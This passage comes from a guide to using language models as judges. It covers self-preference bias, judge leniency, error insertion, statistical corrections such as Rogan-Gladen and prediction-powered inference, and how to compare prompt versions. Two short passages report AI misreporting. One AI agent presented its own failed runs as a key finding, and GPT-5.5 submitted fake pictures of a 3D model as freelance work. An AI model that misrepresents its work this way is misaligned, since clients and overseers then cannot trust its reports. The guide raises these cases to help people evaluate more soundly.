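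In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference on text that the models had not written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences, then graded their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 graded its own choices 0.86 points higher than other models' choices, but most judges gave the strongest selections high grades. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That analysis left out two judges because at least 81% of their grades on every criterion fell on two neighbouring scores, and an average near zero can hide differences between judges. Even so, the result is consistent with the idea that much self-preference depends on the wording of the text.

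Telling a judge who wrote something can recreate the bias. When the same researchers described a selection as "your own selection", the judges scored it about 4.9 on average, compared with 4.5 when it was attributed to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. This is another reason to keep the author's identity out of the judge's prompt.

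Training can link two models whose names suggest no connection, because companies often train one model on text written by another. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote. Two models are related in this sense if one derives from the other or both belong to the same family. For example, suppose the shop uses a large model to write 5,000 sample answers and trains a small, cheap assistant on them. If the large model then judges the assistant, it will be grading answers close to its own style. The paper found this bias harder to detect than others. Part of the reason may be that a team doesn't always know what data a supplier used.

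### A judge from another family

Current models make mistakes and don't always detect them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

If a judge gives its own flawed work a high grade, the cause could be self-preference, poor judgement, or both. For example, in an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that also mistook the failures for a finding would probably pass the report. Showing the judge equally flawed work by another model would help to separate these two causes.

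The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the answers. This is sensible when the shop compares assistants from two companies, and it is easy if a suitable third model exists. But an unrelated judge may be worse at the task, and its training data may still overlap with one assistant's. Awuni and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of family.

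A panel of judges from several families doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In the four-family experiment, the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. If two of three judges are related to one assistant, that assistant has an advantage. The safest way to choose a judge is to have people label answers from both assistants, then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each assistant. A strong judge from a related family may be better than a weak judge from an unrelated one.

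### Questions the judge can't answer

An unrelated judge can still pass a bad answer because it doesn't know the right one. Chen and colleagues found that the models which solved more problems were also better at choosing the correct answer, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. A judge that can't follow the reasoning has to rely on qualities like fluency and confidence, which a wrong answer can also have.

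*No Free Labels* (2025) tested this with human labels of correctness for 1,200 model responses, some of them to new questions about business and finance. Judges could agree well with people overall but still do badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a correct answer written by a person largely solved the problem. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

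The usefulness of a reference answer depends on whether it is correct. If a judge writes its own reference for a question it can't solve, it may grade other answers against its own mistake. GPT-4's own solutions improved its grading of math answers because it could solve many of the problems.

Many judges err mostly by accepting bad answers, whereas ignorance alone would make them err in both directions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, cite a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues in which judges accepted most valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (a specificity below 0.25). However, some of the OpenAI judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested erred only by rejecting correct exam answers.

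Judges can also become more lenient as the systems they grade improve. The Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) describes a test by the Center for AI Safety in which AI agents complete real freelance projects and people decide whether a paying client would accept the work. The center tried replacing those people with judges it had calibrated on older models. The judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. They still ranked the models roughly correctly, so they would have been adequate for choosing the best agent, though not for deciding whether a client should pay for its work. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model file.

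*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts with a few human labels can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A shop that uses the newest model as its assistant and a cheaper model as its judge could be in this position, at least on questions where the judge has no records or reference answer to check against.

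### Too many passing examples

The judge's prompt can also make it lenient. In November 2026, Ahmad and colleagues showed this using answers from a model that answers questions about short videos. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. Its prompt contained four graded examples, and the researchers varied how many were passes.

They checked the judge on 200 fixed answers from NExT-QA, one of their two benchmarks, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge. People accepted 56.5% of these answers. The sensitivities and specificities below follow from the published error counts.

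| Examples in the prompt | Judge accepts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 failures | 58.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 passes, 2 failures (first set) | 55.5% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 2 passes, 2 failures (second set) | 55.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 3 passes, 1 failure | 86.0% | 0.94 | 0.24 |

With three passing examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected. On the full benchmark, the video model's measured accuracy was 82.2%, 26.8 points above the average for the other three sets of examples. On the second benchmark, MSVD-QA, measured accuracy was inflated by 15.6 points. When the examples were skewed as heavily towards failures, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate on both benchmarks.

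With three failing examples, the judge was wrong about almost a third of the answers on NExT-QA, even though it had the correct answer to each question. Its acceptance rate was still close to the human rate because its 33 false acceptances and 30 false rejections nearly cancelled out.

The evidence that the effect goes only one way is weak. The researchers had one set of examples for each kind of skew, and the set with three passes also contained a different mix of questions. They tested one video model and one small judge from 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 settled the cases on which the two human graders disagreed, 30 of the 200 on NExT-QA. The researchers suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so passing examples strengthened that tendency while failing ones only offset it. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases,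 which doesn't suggest a strong tendency to accept.

The advice to balance the examples is still worth following, because it takes no extra effort. Teams tend to collect good answers as examples, which produces the skew that raised the scores. The refund judge's prompt started with one example of each verdict, and the engineer should check the balance whenever she adds more. She can also try several sets of examples. When the prompt contained only one example, the video model's measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%, depending on which example the researchers drew. Part of that variation may come from the video model, which also saw the examples.

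### Inserting known errors

The shop can measure leniency by putting errors into good answers and counting how many of the altered answers the judge passes. This takes few new human labels, because the engineer knows what is wrong with each answer. It also provides plenty of examples of errors that are rare in the logs.

1. Take 100 answers that people have passed, all refusing a late return, and none of which appears in the judge's prompt.
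2. Add one error to each, changing as little else as possible. The promise judge needs errors about promises, because its prompt tells it to ignore everything else.
3. Ask someone who knows the policy to confirm that each altered answer should fail.
4. Run the judge on the originals and the altered answers, in separate requests and without saying which is which.
5. Count the passes for each type of error.

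The results might look like this:

| Inserted sentence | Altered answers | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I've added store credit for the full price." | 25 | 1 |
| "You can swap it for another model instead." | 25 | 2 |
| "Send it back by Friday and we'll still refund you." | 25 | 4 |
| "I'll see what my colleagues can do." | 25 | 11 |

The judge passed 18 of the 100 altered answers, including 11 of the 25 that only hinted at an exception. With so few answers, the true pass rate for such hints could be from about 27% to 63%, and even 27% is too high for the shop. The engineer can add a near miss of this kind to the judge's prompt, then repeat the test with new wordings, because reusing the same sentence might only test whether the judge recognises it.

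The engineer should also check that the judge still passes about 90 of the 100 originals, because a judge that failed everything would catch every inserted error. She should then add a harmless sentence of similar length to some of the originals, such as "You can write to us again at any time." If the judge fails those, it is probably reacting to the awkward addition rather than to a false promise.

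The 82% catch rate does not measure the judge's specificity on live answers, because the engineer chose the mix of errors. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the assistant's own, which the surrounding text often supports. The shop therefore still needs human labels on real failures. The inserted errors are most useful as a quick check after every change to the judge's prompt or model.

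The same method can test for self-preference. The engineer takes 100 good answers from each of the two assistants the shop is considering and inserts the same false promises into both sets. If the judge passes 30 of the altered answers from the assistant in its own model family and 15 from the other, the difference is too large to be luck, and the shop should find another judge before comparing the two assistants.

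## Combining verdicts and human labels into one estimate

Once the shop has measured its judge's errors, it can allow for them when it estimates a pass rate. Suppose the manager wants to know how often the assistant handles late returns correctly, because most of its false promises occur there. The judge grades 1,000 randomly chosen answers about late returns and passes 720 of them. People grade another 200 random answers from the same conversations, and the judge grades those as well:

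| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| People fail | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

People passed 140 of the 200, which gives an estimate of 0.70 with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.064. The 1,000 extra verdicts should be able to shrink that margin, but the shop can't report the judge's 0.72 as its estimate. If the true rate is 0.70 and the judge graded 10,000 answers, its raw rate would be about 0.72 with a margin of ±0.009, a range too narrow to include the true rate.

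### Reversing the judge's errors

The judge's sensitivity in the table is 126/140, or 0.90, and its specificity is 42/60, or 0.70. As in the earlier check, the judge's pass rate combines the good answers it rightly passes with the bad ones it wrongly passes:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The shop knows the judged rate and wants the true one, so it solves the equation the other way:

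true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model judges, and its main example has the same sensitivity and specificity as the refund judge.

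The raw rate can be wrong in either direction:

| True pass rate | Judged pass rate | Error of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

When the true pass rate is 0.75, the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, so the raw rate is correct. At lower true rates, there are more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake, so the raw rate is too high. At higher true rates, the raw rate is too low, and a perfect assistant would score only 0.90. A judged rate above 0.90 would give a corrected rate above 100%. A small excess can be due to chance, but a large one means the judge's error rates have changed or the shop measured them badly.

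The correction has a cost in precision, because it divides by 0.60 and so enlarges every random error in the numbers above the line. Suppose the shop takes the error rates from its earlier final set of 100 good and 100 bad answers. Three sources of uncertainty then add up:

- the judged rate, from 1,000 verdicts: 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 = 0.00020
- the sensitivity, from 100 good answers: 0.70² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.00044
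- the specificity, from 100 bad answers: 0.30² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 = 0.00019

The margin is 1.96 × √0.00083 / 0.60, or ±0.094, which is wider than the ±0.064 from 200 human labels alone. More verdicts would reduce only the first of the three terms.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method adds the judge's average on the 1,000 answers to the average difference between human label and verdict on the 200 that people labeled, without calculating sensitivity or specificity. People passed 140 of the 200 and the judge passed 144, so the average difference is −4/200, or −0.02, and the estimate is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this prediction-powered inference in 2023. Chaganty and colleagues had used essentially the same method in 2018 to correct word-matching scores such as BLEU. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* reports that it made their human labels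 only about 10% more efficient.

The margin depends on how often the judge and people disagree. They disagree on 32 of the 200 answers, so the individual differences have a variance of 32/200 − 0.02² = 0.1596. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 + 0.1596 / 200) = ±0.062

This barely improves on human labels alone. The method gives the judge's average full weight, no matter how little information the verdicts carry. If the judge decided by coin toss, the same calculation would give ±0.099, so adding its verdicts would make the estimate less precise.

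A later version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight. It starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate on the 200 + weight × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

A random sample of 200 may happen to contain too many bad answers. If so, the judge will probably pass a smaller share of the 200 than of the 1,000, and the gap between those shares suggests how far to raise the human rate. Setting the weight to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the unweighted method.

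The best weight depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict human labels. People pass 87.5% of the answers that the judge passes (126 of 144) and 25% of those that it fails (14 of 56), a difference of 0.625. Because the 1,000 verdicts are also a limited sample, the method multiplies this difference by 1,000/1,200, which gives a weight of 0.52.

The margin then follows from the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. For the refund judge it is 0.375, and the margin is

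±0.064 × √(1 − 0.375 × 1,000/1,200) = ±0.053

Human labels alone would need about 291 answers to reach this precision, so the 1,000 verdicts are worth about 91 extra labels.

The three methods give the same estimate in this example only because the judge passed exactly 72% of both groups. If it had passed 740 of the 1,000 instead of 720, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give 0.733, the unweighted method 0.720 and the weighted method 0.710. The extra 20 passes could easily be due to chance, and they change the weighted estimate least.

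### The margins side by side

The last column repeats the calculation for a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95.

| Method | Refund judge (0.90 and 0.70) | Better judge (0.95 and 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±0.064 | ±0.064 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, 100 good and 100 bad answers | ±0.094 | ±0.048 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±0.062 | ±0.042 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±0.053 | ±0.037 |

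The better judge makes all three methods worthwhile and halves the margin of the Rogan-Gladen correction. The order of the methods stays the same, as theory predicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a random labelled sample and an imperfect judge, even the unweighted method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. It also proves that for pass-or-fail grades, the weighted method is as precise as any standard method can be.

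### When the labelled answers are not a random sample

Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, and they have a good reason. Teams often collect labelled sets to study a judge's mistakes, which leads them to include more failures than customers would see. The shop did this when it searched its logs for bad answers. If it combines that set, half good and half bad, with the same 1,000 verdicts, the methods no longer agree:

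| Method | Estimate (true rate 0.70) | What must be the same in both groups of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | The true pass rate |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 0.62 | The average difference between human label and verdict |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 0.56 | The pass rates given by people and by the judge |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.70 | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |

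In the balanced set, people pass 100 answers and the judge passes 120, so the average difference is −0.10 instead of −0.02, and the unweighted method subtracts too much. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works because adding more bad answers changes neither sensitivity nor specificity.

This makes the correction useful when a team can't label new answers each time. The shop could measure the judge's two error rates once, then use them to correct the judged rate every week, even if the assistant gets better or worse.

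But the bad answers must still be of the same kind. If most of them now hint at an exception and the judge's specificity falls to 0.62, the judge would pass 74.4% of answers when the true rate is 0.70. The shop, still using the old specificity of 0.70, would correct this to 0.74, which is four points too high. The same can happen when two versions of an assistant make different mistakes. Labeling a small random sample every few weeks would show whether the error rates still hold.

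Every method in the table also treats the human labels as correct, so the estimate inherits any mistake that the graders share.

### Coverage and the division of labels

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true rate, and for a 95% interval this should be about 95%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge like the refund judge, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. The coverage of their corrected interval stayed close to 95% at every rate. An interval around the raw judged rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few pass rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

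To compute their interval, they also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the good answers, and do the same for the bad ones. Without this, a judge that happened to catch all ten bad answers in a small set would count as having perfect specificity.

They then tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and they used a random 10% of the votes to measure its errors. Coverage for six models was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were wide, with margins from about ±0.09 to ±0.13.

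That much noise can outweigh the benefit of removing the bias. When the researchers ranked the six models by the raw verdicts of another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the ranking never matched the order given by human votes in 100 random splits of the data. With the correction, it matched in 37. But GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave the human order in 86 splits, and correcting them reduced this to 46. When 40% of the votes were used to measure the judge's errors, the correction improved GPT-4.1's results too, from 61 matching splits to 75.

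A team using the Rogan-Gladen correction can narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, to get a rough idea of the error rates, and then dividing the rest so that

bad answers / good answers ≈ (1 / judged rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the refund judge and a judged rate of 0.72, this gives about 80 bad answers and 120 good ones. That barely reduces the margin, from ±0.094 with an equal division to ±0.093. The gain is larger when more of the assistant's answers are good. At a true rate of 0.90, the formula gives about 50 bad answers and 150 good ones, and the margin falls from ±0.097 to ±0.084. An error in the sensitivity matters more than an error in the specificity at that rate, because nine answers in ten are good. A team that mainly wants to know how many false promises its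 judge misses should still collect more bad answers.

The shop can't know which answers are bad until a person has graded them, so if 30% are bad, it has to grade about 333 random answers to find 100 bad ones. Those 333 labels would give a margin of ±0.049 without a judge, about half the margin of the Rogan-Gladen correction. The balanced set therefore makes sense only if the shop already has it or will use it many times.

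### Whether a judge beats human labels alone

A team with 200 labels may do better without a judge. Lee and colleagues compared using labels to measure a judge's errors for the Rogan-Gladen correction with using the same number of labels to estimate the pass rate directly. Even assuming unlimited free verdicts, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs both to be above about 0.85 before the correction can give the better estimate. At 0.90, the correction is better only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

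They placed seven judges on this scale using Chatbot Arena votes on one model, Alpaca-13B. None beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini beat human labels alone in estimating GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge is good enough evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

Newer models have the same difficulty on hard exam questions. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers, which gives 56 pairs of judge and system. The corrected judge needed fewer labels than direct human grading in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

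The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, and using it cut the labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as human grading alone. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could easily look accurate. These comparisons leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label, so the true savings would be smaller.

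These results apply to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is the least precise of the three methods when the labels are random. The weighted method can't do worse than human labels alone if the team knows the best weight, because the team can set the weight to zero.

In practice the gain can be negligible. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini to judge Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with about 41 to 49 human votes for each comparison. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, too wide to be useful for a rate between 0 and 1. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with the unweighted method and 0.27 to 0.30 with the weighted one. The published comparison doesn't include an estimate from human votes alone, but the usual formula gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 for that many votes. The judges therefore seem to have saved no labels. Some judges were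 barely better than chance, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to 1.14, where guessing gives 1.

### The limit on saved labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show why better statistics can't solve this problem. However many verdicts a team collects, its human labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − squared correlation)

times their number. For the refund judge that is 1 / (1 − 0.375), or 1.6. Even with a million verdicts, 200 labels would be worth no more than 320, and the margin would stop shrinking at about ±0.050. The team needs the human labels to learn how the verdicts relate to the truth, and extra verdicts add nothing to that knowledge.

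This formula also explains why a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can save at most half of the labels: its squared correlation is at most one half. The proof assumes that

- each answer simply passes or fails, and so does each verdict;
- the labelled answers are a random sample;
- the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average;
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives good answers.

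The last condition makes most sense when grading a task is about as hard as doing it. To check an exam answer without a key, for example, a judge more or less has to solve the question. When grading is much easier than answering, the limit may not apply. The refund judge has the shop's records and a clear policy in its prompt, and it agrees with people on 84% of answers about late returns, more than the 70% the assistant gets right. The limit of one half doesn't cover this judge, although its own limit of 1.6 is stricter anyway.

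Improving the assistant makes the same judge less useful. Across all live conversations, where 90% of answers are good, the judge agrees with people on 88%, which is below the limit. Its squared correlation with human labels is 0.24, so combining its verdicts with 200 human labels gives at most the precision of about 264 human labels alone. A release decision about a very good assistant therefore still depends mostly on human grading.

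Results on real benchmarks roughly matched the theory. On MMLU, an older set of exam questions, pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value never doubled. Using a judge's probability for an answer instead of a pass-or-fail verdict helped somewhat, but it took only one more model slightly past doubling.

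High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge that passes every live answer agrees with people on 90% of them, but it gives good and bad answers the same verdict, so its verdicts save no labels.

### Planning how many answers to label

A team can use the same arithmetic to work out how many human labels it needs before it starts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the problem as two-stage sampling, a design from survey statistics. The judge grades every answer, then people grade a random sample of them. The team sets each answer's chance of being selected in advance.

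The method first predicts a human label for every answer from the judge's verdict. For the refund judge, the prediction could be 0.875 for a pass and 0.25 for a fail, which are the shares of answers with each verdict that people passed. For each answer with a human label, the method then adds the difference between the label and the prediction, divided by the answer's chance of being labelled. If people grade one in ten answers, each difference counts ten times, because it also represents nine answers that nobody checked.

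Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the labelling chances are right. The team sets the chances itself, so the estimate stays valid even if the judge is terrible. The shop can therefore also label more of the doubtful answers without biasing the estimate. It could label one in four of the answers that the judge failed and one in ten of those that the judge passed, as long as it chose randomly within each group and weighted the labels to account for the different chances.

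When every answer has the same chance of a label, the required number follows from this formula:

labels = total answers / (1 + (total answers / target − 1) / (1 − squared correlation))

The target is the number of labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. Kim's example has a target of 200 and a squared correlation of 0.70, so 65 labels are enough with 2,000 verdicts. The refund judge's squared correlation is 0.375, so with 1,000 answers the shop would need about 135 labels to match the precision of 200 labels alone. Doubling the number of answers would reduce this only to 130, and adding more could never bring it below 125.

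A team has to estimate the correlation from a small pilot. If the estimate is too high, it will label too few answers, so Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value.

Dividing the answers into groups can save a few more labels. In another of Kim's examples, the squared correlation is 0.8 for half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half. The best design uses 33 labels from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101. Splitting the labels badly between the halves wastes many more, since 150 from the first and 45 from the second, or 195 in total, give no better precision than the 94.

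Grouping answers before choosing which ones humans grade can make the estimate more accurate, even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by how confident the model said it was, then simulated human grading of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because many of the labels went to tiny groups. Grouping by confidence can work even when the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as it separates answers with different chances of being right.

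### Small labelled sets

The weighted method works less well when human labels are scarce, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same few labelled answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that automatically applies prediction-powered inference to a spreadsheet of grades. When the weight is uncertain, the package pulls it towards a more stable value. It reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

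Arawjo's simulations also led to a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The refund judge falls just short of 0.4 on late returns. But verdicts cost so little that the shop may reasonably accept a smaller gain if it already has the judge for other reasons.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of a small number of labels by limiting how bad the judge is assumed to be. They start from maximum likelihood, which finds the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed grades most probable. This is as precise as the weighted method when there is plenty of data, but it may give implausible error rates when there is little.

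Their version therefore keeps each error rate within a range that the labelled answers support. With the 200 labels on late returns, it would allow only sensitivities between about 0.86 and 0.92 and specificities between about 0.63 and 0.76. More labels make these ranges narrower. If a true rate lies outside its range, the estimate will be slightly biased, which the researchers accept to reduce random error. Their mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, so the evidence for the ranges comes from experiments.

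On collections of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the weighted method and similar ones. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. A 9% reduction would shrink the shop's margin from ±0.053 to about ±0.050, the same as labelling about 20 more answers. A 30% reduction would shrink it to ±0.044, the same as labelling about 100 more. That may justify the extra complexity if an expert charges hundreds of dollars an hour to label answers, but the manager could probably grade 20 refund answers in less time than an engineer would need to set up the method.

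## Deciding whether a new version is better

When the engineer edits the assistant's prompt, she needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one. She can run both on the same cases and look at the cases whose grade changes. Suppose people grade the answers to 50 refund cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 26 | 4 | 30 |
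| Old version fails | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The pass rate rises from 60% to 70%. But 37 cases got the same grade both times, so all the evidence is in the other 13, of which the new prompt repaired nine and broke four. If the edit made no real difference, each change would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to four, in either direction, is

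2 × (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 0.27

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads in 13 tosses. Luck alone would produce such a result more than one time in four, so the engineer can't yet tell whether the edit helped. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

### How many cases a comparison needs

To get a margin of error, the engineer scores each case +1 for a repair, −1 for a break and 0 for no change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average:

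standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of cases)

With pass-or-fail grades, the variance is roughly the share of cases that changed minus the square of the gain. Here the variance is 13/50 − 0.10² = 0.25, so the standard error is 0.071 and the 95% margin is ±0.14. The true gain could be anywhere from −4 to +24 points. If the engineer had run the two versions on different sets of 50 cases, the margin would have been ±0.19, because one set might have been harder than the other.

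The same variance gives the number of cases she needs:

cases = 7.85 × variance / difference²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share of cases whose grade changes | Cases for a 10-point difference | Cases for a 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 110 | 1,300 |
| 26% | 196 | 2,260 |
| 40% | 306 | 3,480 |

Miller's own example needs 969 questions for a 3-point difference, because it assumes scores with less variance than pass-or-fail grades usually have.

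People can't grade 2,260 pairs of answers after every edit, but a judge can. However, the refund judge's errors raise the number of cases needed. It shows only 60% of a real gain, so a 10-point gain appears as 6 points. It also records false changes when it grades two equally good answers differently. The shop would need about 770 cases instead of 196 if the judge's errors on the two versions were independent, or about 370 if the judge always gave the same verdict to two answers that were both good or both bad.

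### Repeated runs and related cases

Some of the 13 changes may be unrelated to the edit, since the assistant's answers vary between runs. Running each version several times on every case and averaging the grades reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs cut the variance of one model's score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In a comparison on 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The engineer must average the runs for each case before using the formula, because ten runs of 50 cases can't be treated as 500 cases.

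Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a case that the assistant would pass on 60% of runs may become one it always passes, and a case it would pass on 40% may become one it always fails. In a true-or-false example, this triples the smallest variance the evaluation can reach. Lowering the temperature also means testing an assistant that behaves differently from the one customers will use.

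Adding runs and adding cases reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all questions like them. With enough runs, the engineer could learn almost exactly which prompt does better on her 50 cases, but she would still be unsure about the next 50. Two versions can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking that an edit hasn't broken known cases, but a release decision depends on generalized accuracy.

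Past results can show whether to add more cases or run each case more times. A summary of the report, NIST's *New Report*, describes two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to another. On checking whether arguments are valid, the reverse was true. So extra questions would help more with the table problems, and extra runs would help more with the arguments.

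Related cases carry less information than their number suggests. If the 50 refund cases were ten questions in five wordings each, and all five wordings always changed together, the set would be worth only ten cases and the margin would grow from ±0.14 to ±0.31. The engineer can allow for this by treating each group of related cases as a unit:

standard error = √(sum of squared group totals) / number of cases

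A group's total is the sum of its cases' differences, after subtracting the average difference across all cases from each. Miller found that accounting for groups can triple the standard error of a model's score. The largest increase was on a reading test with thousands of questions about a few hundred passages.

### Judge errors that differ between versions

Suppose the judge passes 72% of the old version's answers to 1,000 questions and 80% of the new version's. If its error rates are the same on both versions, correcting for them gives true pass rates of 70% and 83%. The real gain is then 13 points, larger than the 8 points the judge measured.

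But suppose the new prompt makes the assistant's answers more persuasive, including the bad ones, and the judge now catches fewer of those. Its sensitivity stays at 0.90:

| Specificity on the new version | True pass rate of the new version | Change from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.83 | +13 points |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | +10 points |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +5 points |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | −3 points |

The judged pass rate is 80% in every row. If specificity falls below about 0.43, the new version is worse than the old one. People have to grade answers from both versions, because labels from the old version alone can't be used to detect this.

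Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The judge's net error on a version is the share of all answers it wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. The judged difference between two versions is off by the difference between their net errors. In the last row of the table, the net error is 0.13 for the new version and 0.02 for the old, so the judged difference is 11 points too high, and a loss of 3 points appears as a gain of 8.

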